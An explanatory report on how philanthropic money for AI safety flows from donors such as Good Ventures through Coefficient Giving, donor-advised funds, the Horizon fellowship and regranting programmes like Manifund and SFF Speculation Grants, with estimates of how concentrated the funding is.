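# Philanthropic funding networks in AI safety: regranting, fellowships and the placing of alumni in policy institutions

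## Background: who pays for AI safety work and why they fund people

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as testing whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, and public policy, such as rules on what developers must disclose. Companies and governments do some of this work. Much of the rest depends on a few philanthropic donors. Their money supports research groups, think tanks, training courses and the salaries of some people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

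Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have helped fund fellows who work in government offices. The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) directs to charities. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records an award of $2,869,940 in January 2022 for a first class of technology policy fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran that programme while Open Philanthropy incubated it. He then turned it into an independent charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon matches fellows with an office and pays them while they work there. One fellow, a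 data scientist, studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them, and later received an offer to continue in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

These documents establish each link, but they do not show that Moskovitz and Tuna's money funded that particular fellow, because Horizon has other donors. The Washington Examiner describes the 2022 sum as seed money for Horizon, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant record shows grants to individual fellows and some of their host organisations, plus the costs of running the programme.

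### Terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. An early example is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to identify unusually cost-effective charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell. Many AI safety donors and staff come from the movement. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that sympathy with EA had put Coefficient years ahead of other funders on AI safety and also made it a target.

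A foundation is an organisation, such as Good Ventures, that holds charitable money and gives it away. A grant is money that the recipient does not have to repay, usually given for an agreed purpose. An intermediary is a person or organisation, other than the original donor and the final recipient, that influences or handles a grant. Open Philanthropy was an intermediary between Good Ventures and Horizon, and Horizon is one between its donors and its fellows.

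A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. Public filings name the sponsor but not the donor. For 2024, the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* list $7.5 million to Horizon from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which sponsor donor-advised funds.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. Zwetsloot, for example, started with a plan for a fellowship but no charity to receive the funds. A fiscal sponsor could have received them for him, and Open Philanthropy's incubation was another solution.

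In AI safety, "fellowship" can mean two kinds of programme. A training fellowship pays people to study or do research in preparation for AI safety or AI policy work. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how societies should govern AI, runs a typical one in Washington, where participants spend the summer on a research project under an expert supervisor (GovAI, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). A placement fellowship selects people, finds them a government office or think tank, and pays them while they work there. Horizon's fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

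The work a placed fellow can influence depends on the host institution. A legislative office drafts bills and letters and advises an elected member on how to vote. A regulator writes and enforces binding rules under powers granted by the legislature, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does for exports. A government AI testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reports the results, so a fellow there is more likely to influence the evidence behind a decision than the decision itself.

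### From small donations to a billion dollars a year

Before 2015, a few research nonprofits with small budgets did most AI safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, founded in 2000, relied largely on individual donors, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Some of their people later moved into grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser was the Berkeley institute's executive director before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2015, according to his Open Philanthropy profile. He later led its grantmaking on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

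Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety that year. Berger and Oehlsen write in their insider account, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that few other philanthropists were then working in the field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10 per cent or more within 20 years. In 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. It also became the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University think tank where Zwetsloot worked before he started the fellowship.

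Smaller funds developed alongside it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, dates the Long-Term Future Fund to 2017, when it began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund's grants were typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and often went to individuals or new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

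For most of 2022, AI safety appeared to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a public supporter of effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues that February. Within months it had committed more than $100 million across AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, grantees lost money they had planned to use, and the bankruptcy estate later demanded that some return money they had already received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. FTX's collapse left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy than people in it had expected.

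AI safety funding has grown steeply since 2025. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient is expanding quickly mainly because its staff think transformative AI may be only a few years away and want organisations to be ready for the many new donors they expect. Some channels for new money already exist. Manifund's digest now includes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and Lightcone Commons, a new joint process for several donors. A Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

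### Why people as well as papers

Early on, Open Philanthropy spread its AI policy money more widely than research reports or a campaign for a particular law because it did not know which laws would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe could lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by handing the lead to countries with weaker safety standards. Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

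The risk of doing harm makes a grant less cost-effective. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the chance of achieving roughly nothing is instead 40 per cent, with a 20 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Many policy goals looked too expensive by this calculation, so Open Philanthropy leaned towards research, institutions and "talent pipelines", which might prove useful whichever policy turned out to be right.

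I would not press this reasoning too far.

A trained official will eventually back some policy, and nobody can tell whether the official is helping without knowing whether that policy helps. Funding people postpones the uncertainty about which policies help. This is worthwhile if they learn something in the meantime, or if they judge better than whoever would otherwise have had the job.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, argues that the US government lacks the expertise to write sound technology policy and cannot easily hire it, because recruitment is slow and private employers pay technologists far more. It adds that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs enter government. That figure does not show how many the government needs, but Congress does look thinly staffed. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*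 that no member of the House appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI until Representative Nathaniel Moran advertised such a post in October 2026. Most aides handle AI alongside several other subjects and get their technical knowledge from committee staff.

While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot found plenty of people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A placement fellowship moves that risk from the host office to the donor, since the office can try someone out at little cost. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the main barrier is the cultural gap between engineers and government hiring managers. He wanted to keep fellows' pay modest so that the programme would not attract people who would later refuse a government salary. He conceded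 that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" because they are too small to meet the government's needs.

Another reason to fund people is that someone who joins a young field early and stays has a fair chance of becoming senior in it. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, makes a related argument about compounding in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), using the example of MATS, a training fellowship for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now number around 100, and MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But Berger chose a successful program as his example. MATS also accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that strong might well have entered the field without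 it.

Muehlhauser's favourite precedent dates from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the security of its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, then helped draft the law that the two senators introduced, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle thousands of warheads. Muehlhauser uses the story only to show that technology governance can have a very large effect, and he acknowledges that his own grants may never match it. His informed view, argued in his post *lukeprog's Quick takes*, is that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people who work out of public view for years, the kind of people he is paid to fund. His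 examples of such progress include export controls on chips and the safety policies of AI companies.

By 2026 the funders themselves were short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was unconvinced, saying he could name five organisations ready to absorb an extra $10 million each. The reply was that some groups were waiting for a review that staff had no time to do, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. The shortage of grantmakers therefore depends partly on how closely a funder wants to examine grants before making them.

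All these arguments would apply to any capable technologist, whatever their views on AI risk, but Open Philanthropy's first descriptions of its fellowship also included a narrower aim. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a goal of enlarging the community of people who work where US policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated" priorities. (Longtermism is the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally.) In a question-and-answer thread, *AMA*, the organisers said they were particularly excited to support fellows who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. Horizon, an independent body, by contrast told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host offices entirely determine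 what fellows do.

The first class partly supports both descriptions. According to Open Philanthropy's list, ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. Three had worked at research centres known for concern about catastrophic or long-term risk. Others had quite different backgrounds. A computational astrophysicist who had been at the chipmaker Nvidia joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and a former doctoral student who had studied algorithmic fairness went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology.

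## How money travels from donors to grantees, and how much of it can be traced

Good Ventures holds Tuna and Moskovitz's charitable money, but it does not appear to employ the people who choose its grants. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for July 2022 to June 2023, the annual tax return of a US private foundation, lists the couple as unpaid directors who each work about an hour a week, and lists no employee paid more than $50,000. That year the foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions and paid out about $321 million in grants. Its assets reached $7.9 billion by June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*.

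Coefficient Giving's staff select the grants. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* describes Good Ventures as distributing grants in partnership with Coefficient. Tax filings list Good Ventures as the payer of many of these grants, so searching the filings for Coefficient or Open Philanthropy will miss them.

### What each intermediary decides

At Coefficient Giving, a grant begins with one employee, the primary investigator, who examines a proposal and recommends a sum. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Some proposals arrive through open calls, and others are renewals. Increasingly, the staff decide what new organisation is needed, recruit a founder and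 help to start it, as Muehlhauser explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

A donor adviser researches charities for wealthy clients and recommends grants to them. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is the largest specialist adviser in AI safety. Manifund reports that Longview seeks clients who will give at least $1 million a year, and that its private funds accept donors giving more than $100,000. Smaller donors could use its Emerging Challenges Fund, which it is now closing. Longview told them they would not need to investigate each organisation's budget, its track record or the chance that someone else would have funded it. The fund made six grants in 2025, and part of the money went to "talent pipelines" into government.

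Founders Pledge, which recommended Horizon, also combines advice with a pooled fund. The fund gave just over $1 million to projects on frontier AI (the most capable models) in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. Its research for the Horizon recommendation consisted of interviews with several current and former fellows and with people who work in US policy. It acknowledged that it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers.

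Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It finds most grantees itself and does not answer most proposals. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin takes applications of one to three pages with a CV, and aims to respond within 21 days. Jan Beckers, a technology investor, committed €50 million to the fund in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years.

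A pooled fund combines several donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants. Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister organisation, has well over a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund aims to fill urgent gaps that slower funders would miss. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started it in 2023, and it has made more than 150 grants with roughly one full-time staff member. It has no open application process.

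The sponsor of a donor-advised fund has much less say in what gets funded. Once a donor pays money in, it legally belongs to the sponsor, but the donor recommends a charity, and the sponsor checks that it is eligible and sends the payment. People use these accounts for ordinary reasons, such as giving away shares in a good year and choosing the charities later. Sponsors also pay one another, which makes donors even harder to trace. Kindora's *National Philanthropic Trust* lists a single 2025 grant of $366 million from the trust to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also sponsors donor-advised funds. If a donor moves an account from one sponsor to another and then recommends a grant, the charity's record shows only the second sponsor.

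### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's digest of 1 November 2026 has the most complete public estimates of AI safety giving. The last column gives the main reason to treat each row with caution.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025 includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No published list of AI safety grants |
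| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2026 is a target that Longview has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 is an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | 2026 comes from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 2026 leaves out three smaller rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round only, with no results published |
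| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | The fund publishes no yearly accounts |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2026 awards not announced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Coefficient supplies part of the money |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | Estimated from a commitment over several years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Some of this is other funders' money |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 2025 is its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |
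| **Total** | **about $566m** | **about $1.85bn** | |

By a rough estimate, Coefficient's $409 million is 72 per cent of the 2025 total, and its expected $1 billion is 54 per cent of the 2026 total.

Some dollars appear twice, but these overlaps are small compared with the totals. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so that sum may be in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. In 2025 Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and now also makes grants.

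The definition of AI safety makes more difference. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding Coefficient's AI fund ($324 million) to a second fund ($85 million) that also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million would put its share at 69 per cent. Manifund also describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks in general, but it seems to be for AI alone, because Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year.

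Missing figures matter most when comparing 2025 with 2026. Astralis and the GTR fund have estimates for 2026 but not for 2025, although both were already making grants. Excluding both raises Coefficient's 2026 share to 57 per cent, and excluding the OpenAI Foundation as well raises it to 67 per cent. Most of the apparent fall from 72 per cent in 2025 therefore depends on three estimates, the largest of which is for a foundation that has not yet named its AI safety grantees. Coefficient's share may well be falling, but there is little evidence of a steep fall.

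Coefficient's public grants list is also incomplete. It includes $287 million in grants under the two funds for 2026, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The list omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Records for smaller funders also have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. Trace, a Manifund database of AI safety grants, lists an estimated $47 million in total giving by the Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9 per cent of it.

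### Shared donors and independent judgment

Counting funds overstates the number of separate donors. Jaan Tallinn was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him. Moskovitz is paying $29.0 million (46 per cent) of the $63.1 million the fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn supports as well. If those sums are in addition to Good Ventures' $1 billion, Moskovitz and Tuna are providing about 56 per cent of the 2026 total.

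Coefficient also advises donors other than the couple. Muehlhauser wrote that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises, some with billions to give. Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. Newly rich donors who follow its advice add funding but may not add independent judgment about which grants to make.

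People with different judgments can still allocate the same donor's money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund, several evaluators score applicants through the S-process, and their choices do not simply copy Coefficient's. Muehlhauser said he did not recognise many of the grantees in a recent batch, and that in some other cases he had information that made him doubt the grant. One reader of his post suggested that Coefficient share such information with the fund. That would probably prevent some bad grants, but it would also make the two funders more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

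Moskovitz and Tallinn still make the final decisions on grants. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher because of his public statements and announced that the funders would not pay the remainder.

BlueDot's independence from Coefficient is less clear. In September 2026 Coefficient closed its own programme of grants for people moving into AI safety careers, sent applicants to BlueDot and gave BlueDot money to support them. BlueDot's staff now decide who gets a career grant of up to $200,000. They may fund an applicant whom Coefficient would have rejected, which is a gain in independence. But BlueDot would find it harder to keep a policy that Coefficient strongly disliked, because Coefficient supplied at least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

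Some evaluators also work for more than one funder. Zhang advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety while running the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and sharing an experienced evaluator may be worthwhile. But an applicant whom Lundin finds unconvincing benefits less from having two places to apply.

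Open applications are another way to get a different view. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, expects many of its best grants to be ones it "wouldn't have known to solicit". But Muehlhauser found at Coefficient that many important gaps had attracted no good applications, so his team went looking for founders. These positions are compatible, because a funder with a clear strategy will find what it is looking for, while somebody else needs to fund the things it has not thought of. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total, so there is not much money for funding those other things.

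How grantees adjust to a dominant funder is harder to document, and most of the evidence comes from the funder. Muehlhauser said that some Coefficient grantees still look for other money because they want a wider range of funders, and that such money is scarcer than Coefficient's. Coefficient also says it has encouraged grantees to bring it larger plans. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Epoch AI figure is more than double Coefficient's support for it over the previous four years. Grants of this size change how large an organisation becomes and how much it would lose if Coefficient left.

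None of this shows that a grantee changed a research finding or a policy position to please Coefficient. A grantee that had done so would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of a known case is weak reassurance. In his annual letter, Berger warned his staff of a milder danger, that they would believe they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He prefers to guard against this by funding any opportunity that is cost-effective enough, whether or not it fits Coefficient's strategy. That leaves room for grantees' own ideas, though Coefficient still decides what counts as cost-effective.

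### Following the money to Horizon

Horizon's funding is unusually easy to check, because both Horizon and its largest known donor file public returns. Grantable lists 13 grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, worth $30.1 million. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39 per cent. Organisations that run donor-advised funds gave $17.7 million, with about $14 million coming from National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the rest from Vanguard Charitable and Daffy. The public record may not name the original donors of up to 59 per cent of the listed money, so it is unclear whether any of it came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

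The Good Ventures grant can be traced in both the donor's and the recipient's tax returns. The foundation's return lists $11,837,990 to Horizon for "general support", which Horizon could spend as it chose. Horizon's 2022 return, reproduced by the nonprofit database Civic Intelligence, reports $11,937,990 in contributions. The difference of exactly $100,000 matches the size of a grant that Grantable lists from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

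Horizon's published return omits donors' names, but its figures support the match. US charities that rely on public support must report how much of it they have, and a private donor's gifts count only up to 2 per cent of total support. For Horizon that limit was $238,760. It reported public support of $338,760, which is what one very large donor and one donor of $100,000 would produce. Good Ventures therefore supplied about 99 per cent of Horizon's income in its first year. Grantable dates the grant to 2023, presumably because Good Ventures' accounting year ended that June, but Horizon had the cash by December 2022.

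Grantable lists a $6.5 million grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to Horizon in 2022, but Horizon's reported income for that year is too low to accommodate it. The grant cannot all belong to 2023 either, since Cause IQ, another database of filings, shows only $3.9 million in contributions that year. Even 2023 and 2024 together leave at most $5.3 million of Horizon's income unexplained after subtracting the other listed grants. All the listed grants total $30.1 million, slightly more than Horizon's entire revenue for the three years, which was $29.4 million including investment income. Different accounting years may explain the mismatch, or Grantable may have the wrong year, amount or recipient. Without this grant, Good Ventures' share of the listed money rises from 39 to 50 per cent.

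Even perfect records would not show which donor paid for a particular fellow. Horizon had spent $9.7 million by the end of 2024, less than Good Ventures' single grant. The accounts are consistent with Good Ventures having paid for every fellow until then, but also with later donors having paid for some of them while Good Ventures' money went into savings.

Horizon finished 2024 with $19.9 million in net assets, equal to almost four years of spending at that year's rate. Founders Pledge argues that extra donations can help Horizon achieve more without displacing other funders. Given those savings, that is plausible if the fellowship is about to grow quickly, but much less so otherwise.

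Horizon also passes some money on. Cause IQ lists Horizon fellowship grants of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. A fellow's pay can therefore come from Good Ventures through two charities. Good Ventures also made fellowship grants that did not go through Horizon, so a search for Horizon's name would not find them. Its return for the same year includes $239,061 to Georgetown University for fellowships in AI and cybersecurity and $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for a technology policy fellowship.

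### Individual donors and new money from AI companies

Outside the large foundations, a few individuals' gifts are easy to trace. Anton Makiievskyi provided $1 million for grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, which divided it among 33 of 581 applicants and published the results. Promises are less reliable evidence of giving. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. Lightcone Commons at first listed as funders two anonymous donors offering at least $5 million between them, then removed them.

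The largest potential source is the staff of AI companies. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release nearly $40 billion, 5 per cent of which would equal the total in Manifund's table for 2026. How much would reach AI safety depends on share prices, how quickly people give and whether they care about the field at all. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

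Very little is public about what these employees have given so far. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Berger replied that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient directed $200 million from other donors in 2025 but does not break that sum down by the donors' employers. Grantees' tax filings are little help, since an employee can give shares through a donor-advised fund.

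Funders already disagree about whether to accept this money. Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient is recruiting donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and its rule against keeping equity in AI companies applies only to its own investments, not to its donors' wealth. The expected money is already affecting budgets. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, citing growth in future funding.

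## Regranting: giving individuals a budget to grant from

Regranting lets individuals, most of whom have another job in the field, choose grants in place of a funder's staff. A donor provides a budget, the individual (the regrantor) recommends how to spend it, and an organisation checks the recommendations and pays out the money. Supporters say this is quicker than a conventional application and reaches people a large funder has never heard of. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, publishes the size of each regrant and the names of the regrantor and recipient, so its programme is the easiest to examine.

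### One grant from donor to recipient

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200 to spend six months testing a new way to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group became Timaeus, a research organisation, and Manifund now presents the grant as its greatest success.

The programme had about $2 million to give away that year, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Donors pay into a registered charity, Manifold for Charity. Manifund divided the money among 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. The anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000. Donors can add to the budget of someone they trust, but they cannot veto a grant afterwards. Manifund takes 5 per cent for its costs. It prefers this to raising its own funds separately,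 according to Manifund's *Ways to give*, because donors who think the service is not worth the fee will stop paying it.

Regrantors then look for something to fund, either among people they already know or among the proposals that anyone can post on the site. Hoogland's team posted one on Manifund, saying that it had no other funding yet and had applied to two other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The main regrantor to back it was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's review of its own grants, Richardson explains that Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS.

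Regrantors post a public explanation of each grant. Manifund's staff then check that the payment is legal and fits the charity's mission. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to regrantors most of the time. It applies a stricter standard to projects in which the regrantor is involved, and it generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries. Once Manifund approves a grant, the recipient can withdraw the money from their account on the site. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation.

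Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, worth $5.1 million in total, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, accounts for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million. Half of the 146 were for about $6,000 or less, and some paid for a student's trip to present a paper. Four grants of $100,000 or more made up a quarter of the cycle's money.

Manifund says 13 regrantors gave the $2 million. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, directed about $450,000. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of grants, perhaps because they stepped back before spending anything.

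Little of this money went to policy. The list includes $12,000 for an AI governance exchange focused on China and $10,000 for a campaign making the case for a US–China AI treaty. As a charity, Manifund does not generally allow donations to lobbying or political campaigns. In its plans for 2026, Manifund acknowledged that past grants had leaned towards technical research and proposed several regrantors who work on policy and advocacy.

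### Three other ways to hand out budgets

| Programme | Source of the money | Budget per person | How a budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2025 | Several donors | $100,000 or more | Donors or staff add to it |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | FTX | $100,000 to a few million dollars | Staff add to it |
| Speculation Grants | Jaan Tallinn | About $400,000 to $500,000 | A formula based on later evaluation |
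| Self-funded regranting, 2026 | The regrantor | $50,000 or more | The regrantor adds to it, or investments pay off |

Manifund took the idea from the FTX Future Fund, which had invested $1 million in Chen's earlier company, Manifold Markets, on a regrantor's recommendation. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* introduced a trial with 21 people. By April 2022 more than 100 people had budgets, at least 50 others could recommend grants without a budget, and the fund had set aside more than $100 million for six months. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours. The fund did not publish its regrantors' names. It paid them, partly according to whether it later backed the same projects itself.

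*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that by mid-June these regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. Sixty of the grants, worth $11 million, were for AI. Eleven grants of at least $500,000 accounted for $23 million of the total. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Manifund's launch post gave the sum set aside, about $100 million, as the amount distributed. Regrantors would have had to give away another $69 million between June and October to reach that figure.

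After FTX went bankrupt that November, some researchers tried to return their grants before a court could order them to, according to ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. One student who had lost his funding could not find a replacement and left his university on 1 February 2023, according to the version of the report in MalaysiaNow (2023). Days later FTX asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue. The request did not name the Future Fund.

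Bankruptcy law allowed two kinds of claim to recover payments. One covered payments made in the 90 days before the filing. The other reached back two years, but a lawyer at Open Philanthropy explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* that it was harder to prove and tended to be used for large or irregular payments. The Future Fund had opened only that February, so all its grants fell within the two years. More than 100 people had shared the decisions, but every grantee depended on one company for its grant.

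The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 volunteer regrantors, whom it calls "speculators". Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct, and invited applications on his blog. Speculators can act within a week of an application but have no deadline.

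A Speculation Grant is an advance on a grant from the fund's main round. If an applicant receives $50,000 from a speculator and the main round later recommends $80,000, the fund pays another $30,000. If the main round recommends less than $50,000, the applicant keeps the full $50,000. Only applicants with a Speculation Grant are guaranteed a place in the main round, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Speculators therefore also largely determine which applicants are considered for much larger sums.

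After the round, a formula adjusts each speculator's budget. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The evaluators in the main round compare each dollar of her grant with the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in that round, and they judge the whole grant to be worth $33,000 by that standard. Tallinn decides how much to put back into all the budgets together, in this case three times the total value of the Speculation Grants. Alice's new budget is therefore:

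$150,000 + (3 × $33,000) = $249,000

With that multiplier, Alice would break even if the evaluators valued her grant at a third of its cost. If she is also an evaluator, the calculation leaves out her own scores.

The formula gives speculators feedback within months, whereas research results can take years. But the evaluators are also judging early, so the formula rewards Alice more for agreeing with them than for being right. She can fund something they will dislike, but she will probably have less to spend next time. That weakens one of the main reasons for having speculators, which is to fund things that a panel would miss.

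The third variant is self-funded regranting, which Manifund has offered since 2026 to anyone with at least $50,000 to donate. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the grant agreements signed and makes the payments. This is useful because most donor-advised funds support only established charities, while many regrants go to individuals or new groups. Manifund also handles investments and loans, such as the $400,000 that JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund lent to Ink & Switch. Repayments generally go back to the regrantor's account to fund something else.

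Manifund also wants regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, and has tested this with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao. When regrantors supply all the money, nobody is delegating a decision to them, so the arrangement is closer to an ordinary donation with good administration. Other donors can still read the public explanations to see what someone with technical knowledge chose to support.

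### A committee fund and why it closed

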